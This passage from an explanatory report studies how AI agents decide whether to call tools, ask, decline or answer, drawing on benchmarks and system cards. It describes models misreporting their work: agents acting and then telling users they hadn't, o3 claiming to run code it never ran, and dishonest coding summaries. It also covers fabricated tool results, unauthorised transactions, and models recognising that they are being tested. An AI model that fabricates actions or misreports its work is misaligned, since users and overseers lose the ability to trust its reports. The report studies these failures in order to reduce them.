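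The losses on simple questions are probably overstated. The researchers seem to have used the same attempts without tools both to choose the simple questions and to set the baseline, which favours answering without tools. GPT-5.2 also made only one call per ten simple questions. Those calls could explain its whole loss only if more than four in ten turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tool descriptions in the prompt, or chance, may account for part of the loss.

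### Does the model know when it needs a tool?

Wu and colleagues also let each model decide whether to search. The table gives scores for the description task and, in brackets, the share of items on which the model searched. "Best in hindsight" uses the better of the two results for each item.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
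| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

On the same task, Mistral never searched and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing, because it often searched for the wrong items. No real agent could match the hindsight scores, because picking the better of two results after the fact raises the average even when the difference is random.

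Wu and colleagues measured perceived need by asking the models questions such as whether they knew the answer, without mentioning any tool. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed none, and it both overestimated and underestimated its true need. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's statement about what it knows predicts what it will do, or that the statement or the action matches what it needs.

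Zeng and colleagues found a similar result by sampling 1,024 answers to each maths question without tools. Models didn't consistently make fewer tool calls on questions they more often got right without them. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it nearly always got right, but both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they nearly always got wrong.

### When2Call

When an agent shouldn't call a tool, it still has to choose between asking, declining and answering. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduces a test that scores all three of these choices as well as calling a tool. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model called the right tool correctly, or at best whether it refrained from calling one, but not what it did instead.

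They started with questions that people had written for another tool-calling benchmark. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, removed those that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. It then turned the remaining ones into three kinds of item:

- **Call.** The question stays as it was, and the correct choice is the original tool call.
- **Ask.** Mixtral removes the value of one required argument from the question. The correct choice is to ask for it.
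- **Decline.** Mixtral writes a related question that the tool can't answer, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool holds only student records.

Mixtral also wrote the incorrect answer options for each item. The final test has 1,295 items where the model should call a tool, 1,062 where it should ask and 1,295 where it should decline. In a manual check, about 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were sound.

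Every question in When2Call requires a tool, so a direct answer is never correct. The benchmark can therefore show that a model calls a tool when it should ask or decline, but not that it looks up something it already knows. The term "over-calling" covers both mistakes. At an airline, calling a tool instead of asking or declining could change the wrong booking, while an unnecessary lookup usually wastes a little money.

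The scores are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of three OpenAI models, chose correctly 64% of the time. The Llama 3 models called tools almost regardless of the question. Qwen 2.5 and the xLAM models often correctly refrained from calling a tool, but they rarely declined when they couldn't help, and instead answered directly or asked for more information. Larger models weren't consistently better.

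Ross and colleagues also used the four options for training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate correct responses, while preference training teaches it to favour a correct response over a wrong one. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's results after each kind of training. The last two columns come from the older benchmark and measure whether the model makes correct calls and whether it refrains from calling when every tool is irrelevant.

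| Training | When2Call | Correct calls | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-calling data | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| The same, plus When2Call examples | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Existing data, then When2Call preferences | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Imitation made the model more restrained but worse at calling tools. Preference training avoided that loss, perhaps partly because half of its examples contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, although a 4-billion-parameter version's calling accuracy still fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The gains on When2Call may partly reflect familiarity, since the same language model wrote the training and test items. The gain in restraint on the older benchmark is better evidence that the training generalizes.

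### A built-in preference for calling

Shi and colleagues used When2Call in 2026 to test six small models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. The models called a tool 92–99% of the time when a call was right, but chose correctly only 2–42% of the time when a call was wrong.

The researchers asked whether the models favour calling even when the internal evidence is balanced. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features were more active just before the model called a tool, and others just before it asked a question. Let *x* be the average activity of the calling features minus that of the asking features. They fitted the model's choices to

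P(call) = σ(*βx* + *β*₀)

where σ converts any number into a probability and σ(0) = 0.5. If the choice depended only on which features were stronger, *β*₀ would be zero, and the model would call half the time at *x* = 0. Instead *β*₀ was positive for all six models. Qwen3.5-4B had an 89% chance of calling at *x* = 0.

This suggests a built-in preference, but equal activity in two sets of features doesn't necessarily mean equally strong evidence. The researchers therefore shifted the models' internal activity to cancel the estimated preference. Five of the six models then correctly refrained from calling a tool 4–17 points more often, but correctly called one 2–9 points less often. Overall accuracy rose by up to 5 points for the Qwen and Ministral models, but Gemma 3 4B didn't improve and Gemma 3 1B got worse.

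Adding one sentence to the prompt had much larger effects: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." Ministral 3 8B's restraint rose from 42% to 87%, but its rate of calling when it should fell from 92% to 36%. The same sentence helped Qwen3.5-9B overall, and on a second benchmark of 100 tasks it raised that model's accuracy from 70% to 91%, more than the internal correction did. Developers should therefore test such a line on complete requests as well as incomplete ones before relying on it.

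### When2Tool and the limits of prompting

When2Tool covers the choice that When2Call leaves out, between calling a tool and answering directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built it from 18 small environments that test three kinds of limit:

- **Calculation.** The easy tasks include 20 + 20, and the hard ones include arithmetic with trillions.
- **Knowledge.** An easy question asks for the capital of France. A hard one asks about an invented place that no training data could contain.
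- **Long procedures.** The model predicts what a program will print, from one simple sum to 20 rounds of a loop.

One study tested six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, almost two per task.

The researchers then changed the system prompt. The table compares two of their instructions with a method that reads the model's hidden state. It shows the average change per task relative to the ordinary prompt.

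| Method | Easy: calls | Easy: accuracy | Hard: calls | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.3 points | −0.04 | −1.9 points |
| Tools are "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.35 | −11.1 points |
| Hidden-state probe | −0.66 | −1.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

The mild instruction had almost no effect, and the stronger one also removed calls that the models needed. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It made fewer calls under the stronger instruction, with almost no loss on hard tasks and a gain on the others. Larger models may therefore respond better to such prompts.

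Telling models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some Qwen models on easy tasks. But Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% because the model often announced a call without making it.

### Reading the hidden state

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers reveal the need for a tool before the model writes its first word. Their probe works as follows:

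1. The model attempts 900 training tasks without tools. The researchers label a task "no tool needed" if it succeeds and "tool needed" if it fails.
2. For each task, they record the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p* that the model needs a tool.
4. For a new task, the probe calculates *p* from the hidden states and compares it with a threshold chosen by the developer.
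5. If *p* is below the threshold, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
6. The model continues from that sentence. It can still do the opposite.

A higher threshold avoids more calls but risks skipping necessary ones. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

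Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe assigned the higher probability to the task that needed it 89–96% of the time. It also worked well within each difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the method made 38% fewer tool calls, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, and the researchers had to force the format of the reply to regain control.

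Wu and colleagues trained a similar estimator and found that it usually predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own statements did. But a tool doesn't always help when a model needs one. On the hard arithmetic problems, the estimator raised Mistral's call rate from 5% to 43%, but the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Estimators trained to predict the benefit of a call were less reliable, since the benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

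These methods need access to the model's hidden states. A developer who uses GPT or Claude through an API can't see them, so only the model's provider could add such a probe.

### Cases where the agent should not act

Declining well is harder to test, because an agent can look careful by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and, for the other, decline or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the request, the data or the tools.

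Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and take a window seat on the next one. In one test case the next flight has a window seat available, and in the other it doesn't. An agent passes the pair only if it makes the change in the first case and leaves the booking unchanged in the second.

An agent that refuses 90% of requests at random would pass 90% of the tasks where it should hold back, but only 10% of the tasks where it should act. Its chance of passing both tasks in a pair is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and no agent that ignores the details can average more than 25%.

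Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models completed 81% of the tasks where they should act but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 92% for acting and 44% for holding back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back (79%) than at acting (77%).

Models held back least reliably when instructions or evidence conflicted, and did better when a suitable tool was missing. They were no more careful when a task would change data than when it only required a report, although a wrong change usually does more harm than a wrong report.

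In the scenarios where the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it hadn't.

In another 18% of those runs, the agent neither took the harmful action nor clearly refused. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user needs to know that the work has stopped, but they do less harm than an unwanted cancellation.

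### Answering from memory when the world has changed

The opposite error is hard to notice because the agent answers fluently and nothing appears to go wrong. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models on events that happened after their training. In one example, the direct question is whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book on programming languages, and an agent fails it by suggesting Hoare.

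The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model named the person in all three trial answers without search. So if a model with search left the person out, it had probably found the news. The table gives accuracy on deaths when every model used the same search tool.

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, low effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
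| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% |

"Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the indirect questions at low effort and 23% at high effort, even though the system prompt gave the date and told it to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly 80% of the time at both settings.

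The models did better with people who had left public office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office because officeholders change often, but rarely check whether someone is alive. An airline agent might likewise check today's seat availability but not whether a lounge is still open, and so recommend one that closed last month.

### Which error is more common?

Most of these tests can reveal only one of the two errors. For example, every question in BlindToChange requires a search, while a simple maths question requires no tool. A fair comparison needs both kinds of question.

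Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 questions on common knowledge and 200 on news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions and none of the common-knowledge questions. It often chose "not enough information" when it could have searched for the answer.

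The comparison between models is uncertain because a fault in the test kept GPT-5 mini from seeing an instruction that discouraged unnecessary searches, which Mistral and Grok did see. But for all three models, missed searches outnumbered unnecessary ones. GPT-5 mini searched more often when a news question contained a cue such as "recent" or a year (98% of questions with a cue, 82% of those without).

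On questions about government services, call rates varied even more. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *CIVI* that Gemini 3 Flash ran a search for 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 for 99.8%. Yet Gemini answered more of them correctly, 62% compared with DeepSeek's 51%. The models differ in many other ways, but a high search rate doesn't guarantee good answers.

Training can make a model call tools too often or too rarely. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, a search agent trained only on whether its final answers were right, ran a search for every question. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that agents trained this way sometimes didn't search at all when they should have.

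Unnecessary tool calls are more common among small open models, especially when a tool seems to fit the request but an argument is missing or the model could answer without one. For larger commercial models with web search, the bigger problem seems to be failing to search when they should, especially at low effort and when nothing in the request suggests that a fact may have changed. In both cases, the wording of the request seems to influence the choice more than the model's need for a tool.

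An airline can rely less on that judgement by listing in the system prompt the facts the agent must always look up, such as prices, seats and baggage rules. The harness can also fetch some of these facts before the model replies.

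## What do agents make up when information or a tool is missing?

An agent that skips a lookup may still answer as if it had made one. This is a form of fabrication, which means presenting an invented argument, tool result or completed action as real. An agent can guess without fabricating if it tells the customer that it guessed, as in "I've assumed you want the evening flight." Saying "I've booked the evening flight you asked for" is a fabrication if the customer never asked for it.

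### Where inventions enter the loop

| What the agent invents | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | It calls `change_booking` with a booking number it never looked up | The call fails or changes the wrong booking |
| A tool | It calls `add_bag`, which the airline never built | The harness returns an error |
| A result | `search_flights` times out, and the agent reports three seats left on the 19:40 | The customer plans around seats that may not exist |
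| An action | It writes "I've moved your booking" without calling `change_booking` | The customer turns up on Monday without a seat |

Calling an invented tool usually does the least harm, because the harness has nothing to run. The harm becomes serious when the model writes both the fake call and a fake result into its message as ordinary text. The harness then receives no tool request to reject, so the fake result reaches the customer looking like data.

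Researchers define "tool hallucination" differently. *ToolMATH* (2026) uses the term only for calls to tools that aren't on the agent's list, and counts invented actions and results as reasoning errors. Other papers also include using a real but irrelevant tool, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour.

### Invented arguments

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, began with the kinds of request that tempt an agent to invent an argument. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 real web services, and the researchers sorted the flawed ones into four types:

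- **Missing key information (56.0%).** "Set an alarm to wake me up" gives no time.
- **Errors (17.3%).** The user mistypes a password or a booking number.
- **Requests beyond the tools (15.3%).** No available tool can do what the user wants.
- **Multiple references (11.3%).** The request fits more than one thing, such as two bookings for the same Friday.

The volunteers were writing to order, so the shares may differ among customers who actually want something done.

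The researchers then built a benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, by adding these flaws to 200 requests from an older test that had none. For each request, they wrote the question an agent should ask and the user's answer. If the agent's question is similar enough to the expected one, a program gives the agent that answer.

Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that adds a check before every tool call. The model sees the request and the tool's documentation, and decides whether the request is complete and correct. If something is missing or looks wrong, it asks the user. If no tool fits, it says it can't help. It makes the call only when it has no more questions.

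The table shows results for requests with missing information. Each cell gives the rate without the check, then with it. The models reasoned step by step in both cases.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |
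| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |

With the check, GPT-4o asked many more of the right questions, but its final answers hardly improved. The tasks were hard even when nothing was missing, and GPT-4o succeeded on only 54% of complete requests. The check helped more when no tool could do the job, raising the share of cases in which GPT-4o correctly declined from 10% to 92%.

On complete requests, the check changed success rates by at most 4 points for the four models tested. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions the models asked users on these requests, so the prompt may still cause unnecessary questions. On flawed requests, GPT-4 with the check averaged fewer than 0.4 redundant questions per task. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged between 1.9 and 9.1 when its harness also made it explore several possible sequences of calls.

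All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The check also depends on the model noticing a gap, which OpenAI's models often failed to do in HiL-Bench.

### Why models fill the gap

Wang and colleagues attribute the guessing to next-token prediction, the training in which a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text. This explanation is plausible up to a point. In the tool calls used for training, a field named `booking_number` nearly always contains a booking number. Once the model has written the field's name, it is therefore more likely to continue with six plausible characters than to write that the number is unknown.

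But Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and next-token training can't account for the differences they found. All eight of their models learned by next-token prediction, yet before the check, the share of cases in which they asked the right question about missing information ranged from 0% to 74%. A new prompt raised o3-mini's share from 0% to 78% with no further training. Next-token training can also lead a model to ask, because a question is a likely continuation when the context calls for one.

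Next-token training therefore explains why an invented value looks right, but it explains less well why the model started a call instead of asking a question. Later training may have more influence on that choice. Noisy ToolBench can't test this because it doesn't count invented arguments. It measures whether the agent asked the expected question and made the expected calls, and an agent can fail at both without inventing anything.

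A required field in the schema also pushes the model to guess. The schema for `change_booking` requires a new flight as text, and has no value that means "the customer hasn't said". Some APIs enforce the schema while the model is writing, so the model can't leave the field out. It could write an empty string, but nothing in the schema suggests that the harness would accept one. The model's best chance to ask is before it starts the call, which is when Ask-when-Needed does its check. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the schemas, so we can't tell from their results how much of the guessing comes from required fields.

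### Skipped, ignored and embellished results

An invented result can be hard to spot because the answer may mix it with real data. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates three failures: skipping a tool the question needs, calling the tool but ignoring its result, and adding details the tool never returned. Its 1,000 questions cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, and 750 of them need a tool.

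When a question needs a tool, the tool returns a value that contradicts the one a model would probably give from memory. Suppose an airline agent would answer from memory that an extra bag costs €30, but the price tool returns €47. If the agent calls the tool and still answers "€30", it has ignored the result.

The table shows five of the 19 models in the ranking, which Soni published in July 2026.

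| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the tool's result in almost 40% of the cases where it had one. Llama 3.1 8B also called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none, so a model that readily calls tools may still not use what they return.

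An agent that skips a tool doesn't always fabricate an answer. One that admits it can't find the bag price gets the same label as one that makes up €35. But some models clearly did fabricate. GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid tool calls on these questions, yet several of their answers began with "Per", named a tool and gave a plausible value. GLM is the clearer case, because Mistral may have tried to call tools in a format that the harness didn't recognise.

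Models ignored tool results most often in finance. When a program checked answers for the exact value the tool returned, the median rate across 17 models was 12% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures compete with the tool's result.

Every tool in ToolFailBench works, and the scoring treats every result as true. In real use, a result that contradicts all the model's other information may come from a faulty tool. The agent should then report the €47 and explain why it might be wrong, instead of silently replacing it with €30.

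### Actions that never happened

The best-known example of invented actions comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. TechSpot reported that the research lab Transluce investigated a prerelease version and documented cases where the model described doing things it couldn't have done, such as running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copying the results into its answer. Kian Katanforoosh, who teaches at Stanford, found that o3 also often produced broken website links. These examples don't measure how often o3 made things up, and OpenAI has long since replaced it with newer models.

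OpenAI and Anthropic now test for similar behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two relevant tests:

- **Coding deception.** The model works on programming tasks chosen to tempt it into dishonesty. OpenAI counts final messages that misrepresent what happened, for example by claiming tests the model never ran or work that is supposedly still going on in the background.
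- **Broken search tool.** The task would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention this.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed the search test ten times as often. In slightly updated versions of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times those of GPT-6 Sol, respectively. A developer can't work out from these ratios how often to expect a false report, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to prevent such deception.

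A simulation on 50,319 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks is closer to ordinary use. Monitors flagged minor misbehaviour of any kind in 19.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 14.8% of GPT-6 Sol's, and deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most. GPT-6 Sol also showed signs of recognising a test in more runs (4.8%, compared with 2.6%), which could explain some of the improvement.

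The same card reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

Anthropic tests missing inputs as well as missing tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). The model scored 84.8% on requests that needed a capability it lacked, up from 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model, and 93.8% on requests with missing context, up from 80.8%. An airline agent would face the first situation if it had no `change_booking` tool, and the second if a customer referred to an attached itinerary that was missing.

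Earlier Claude models often wrote a fake tool call and a fake result, as if a database had responded. Mythos Preview instead said that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative. Judging by its score, it may still have failed on about one in seven of the requests that called for a missing capability.

Anthropic has reported progress on false summaries too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a cheaper line of models, so the difference isn't due only to progress over time. But Anthropic also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

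### Does reasoning training increase fabrication?

Reasoning models such as o3 learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training makes models invent more tools. The researchers wrote requests that only a particular tool could fulfil, covering 296 tools, and then withheld that tool. The agent had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, it should say that it can't help. A language model judged whether the agent had instead made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

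| Model | Fabricated with no tool | Fabricated or misused with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained on tool tasks without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained on tool tasks with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

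The researchers trained the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks with the same rewards, but required only one to reason before it acted. Both rates also rose when they trained the model on school maths problems, which involved no tools. The version trained with written reasoning scored almost as well as the original on an instruction-following test (59.8% against 62.4%), so a general decline doesn't explain the change.

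This is good evidence that some reasoning training increases fabrication, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself is the cause. The model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. The reasoning model may fabricate more because it acquired a stronger habit of calling tools.

The prompt may also have contributed. When the agent had an irrelevant tool, the system prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and "then conduct function calling", so a model that followed it would fail the test. The results for Qwen3 are less dramatic than those for Qwen2.5. When no tool was available, turning on thinking in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 led to about four more fabrications in 296 requests.

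Yin and colleagues also found that the internal activity of the model trained on maths had changed more on requests for tools than on maths problems, especially in the early and middle layers. In the late layers, a simple classifier could tell correct responses from fabricated ones a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These measurements don't explain why the differences arise.

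Results from other tests are mixed. In Noisy ToolBench, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 asked the fewest questions without the extra check, but with it they asked about as often as the other models. In ToolFailBench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B added invented details to 1.9% of its answers and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B to 0.8%, a difference of about eight answers. Grok 4.1 Fast, in reasoning mode, added them to 0.1%.

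OpenAI's newer models are the strongest evidence that reasoning and accuracy can improve together. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims were incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 9.6% for its main version. The rate for o3 was 12.7%, almost the same as for GPT-4o (12.9%), which doesn't reason before answering. But the chart measures factual errors when web search was available, and a model could do well on it and still invent a result when the search fails.

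Reasoning training can therefore make small models much more likely to fabricate, but newer systems show that it doesn't have to. The effect probably depends on what else the training rewards, such as admitting that a tool is missing.

### Letting the model write "unknown"

Developers can give the model an honest way to complete a call. The airline could change one field of `change_booking` like this:

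```json
"new_flight": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "The flight the customer chose. Use null if they have not chosen one."
}
```

If the model writes `null`, the harness blocks the call and prompts the model to ask the customer. The booking number should stay required, because the agent can look it up. If `null` were allowed there, the model might skip the lookup and ask the customer unnecessarily.

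This remedy helps only if the model notices the gap, and the evidence for it is indirect. SAGE-Agent, which lets models mark arguments as unknown, did better than an ordinary agent with an ask tool. But it also chose its questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "unknown" option.

### Checking arguments and claims against the log

A harness can also check where each argument came from. For a call to `change_booking`, it could work as follows:

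1. The harness searches the results of `find_bookings` for the booking number. If the number isn't there, it rejects the call and tells the model to look the number up.
2. It searches the results of `search_flights` for the new flight, and rejects the call if the flight isn't there.
3. It checks that the customer chose this flight.

The first two steps catch values that the model invented, but not a choice it made for the customer, because the 07:15 does appear in the search results. The third step is difficult if the customer typed "the later one", but easy if the agent used an ask tool with buttons, because the harness then records the exact choice.

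Developers can check the agent's messages against the log in a similar way. If the agent writes "I've moved your booking", the log should contain a successful call to `change_booking`. This check would catch answers like GLM-4-9B's, which cited tools the model had never called, and also the reverse, seen in AgentAbstain, where an agent acts and then denies it.

ToolFailBench indicates how accurate such checks would be. Its simplest classifier searches the answer for the exact value the tool returned, and by this measure models used tools correctly in 71% of cases on average. The figure was 75% when two language models also judged the answers and the majority decided. The two language models together overruled the exact search in 8.4% of all judgments, often because the agent had given the right value in different words. Exact matching is therefore suitable for booking numbers, but a harness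 that blocked every answer whose wording differed from the tool's output would block many correct ones.

For important actions, the airline can avoid the problem by having the harness write the confirmation from the booking database. The agent can still explain the change, but the customer doesn't have to rely on the agent to know whether it happened.

### Instructions to admit failure

The effects of prompts vary widely. Yin and colleagues told their trained Qwen model, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you," but its fabrication rate with no tool available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Ask-when-Needed greatly increased the share of requests that GPT-4o correctly declined. Both the models and the instructions were very different. Yin and colleagues' instruction only prohibits using tools that weren't provided, while Ask-when-Needed tells the model what to do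 instead and includes examples.

OpenAI's system card suggests that written rules can also have a large effect on newer models. In simulated office tasks designed to cause mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. With a policy that specified when to get the user's approval, its rate fell to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. This test concerns actions rather than false reports, and OpenAI doesn't give a similar comparison for its instructions against deception.

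Yin and colleagues also tried preference training, which taught the model to favour an honest admission over a made-up tool. Fabrication fell to 55.8% when the model had no tool and to 71.4% when it had an irrelevant one, but the average reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that reducing fabrication unavoidably makes an agent less useful. Results from one method on one small model can't establish that, and the preference training for When2Call mostly avoided this loss.

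Developers can also put the instruction in the tool's error message, where the model will read it just before it replies. If `search_flights` times out and the harness returns an empty list, the agent may tell the customer that there are no flights on Monday. It would be better for the harness to return "The search failed. Tell the customer that you could not check, and offer to try again."

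## Can training teach an agent when to ask?

Prompts, checks and error messages work around a model's tendency to guess, while training can change the tendency itself. Several teams tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small open models, and most of their agents completed more tasks afterwards. The hard part is rewarding good questions without rewarding questions in general.

### Does ordinary training discourage questions?

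Reinforcement learning favours whichever of a model's attempts at a task earn the highest rewards. A coding agent's typical task has a complete description, automatic tests and nobody to ask. If the description leaves out, say, a time limit, an agent that correctly guesses 30 seconds earns the same reward as one that made sure. Elfeki and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, and add that training on human preferences doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem either.

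The argument is plausible, but it depends on the user's absence. If a simulated user always answers and the agent's guess would be right half the time, guessing earns an average reward of 0.5 and asking earns 1, so training favours asking even when the reward depends only on the finished task.

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer and a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They dropped the benchmark's requirement to tell the customer certain facts because it interfered with learning to use the tools. The number of turns per conversation rose early in training and then levelled off, and the agents handed fewer customers over to a human. The researchers didn't count questions separately, but nothing in the paper suggests that the agents learned to avoid talking to the customer.

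Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, found the opposite with UserRL, an earlier training method that also uses simulated users. On two benchmarks, conversations became shorter from the start of training, and the agents often acted before they knew enough. One likely reason is that the outcome often gives the model nothing to learn from. If all five attempts at a task fail, an attempt that asked a useful question but then got the booking wrong scores the same as one that asked nothing. Early in training, all attempts at a task had the same outcome for 31–42% of tasks on those two benchmarks and 76–81% on τ²-bench.

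None of this settles the original claim. To settle it, someone would have to train a model on complete tasks with no user and count its questions before and after training. The closest result is probably Yin and colleagues' finding that training on tool tasks made a small model far more likely to invent a missing tool.

### The HiL-Bench reward

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to use `ask_human`, the strict ask tool from their benchmark. One version learned from 120 database tasks and another from 120 software tasks, and the researchers tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end gives the model little idea which questions were good. The reward was instead

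*R* = 0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found / all gaps)

The table works this out for a task with four gaps.

| What the agent asks | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| 2 relevant questions | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 67% |
| 4 relevant questions | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 | 100% |
| 4 relevant and 8 irrelevant questions | 1.2 − 0.8 + 1 = 1.4 | 50% |
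| 4 relevant and 46 irrelevant questions | 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4 | 15% |

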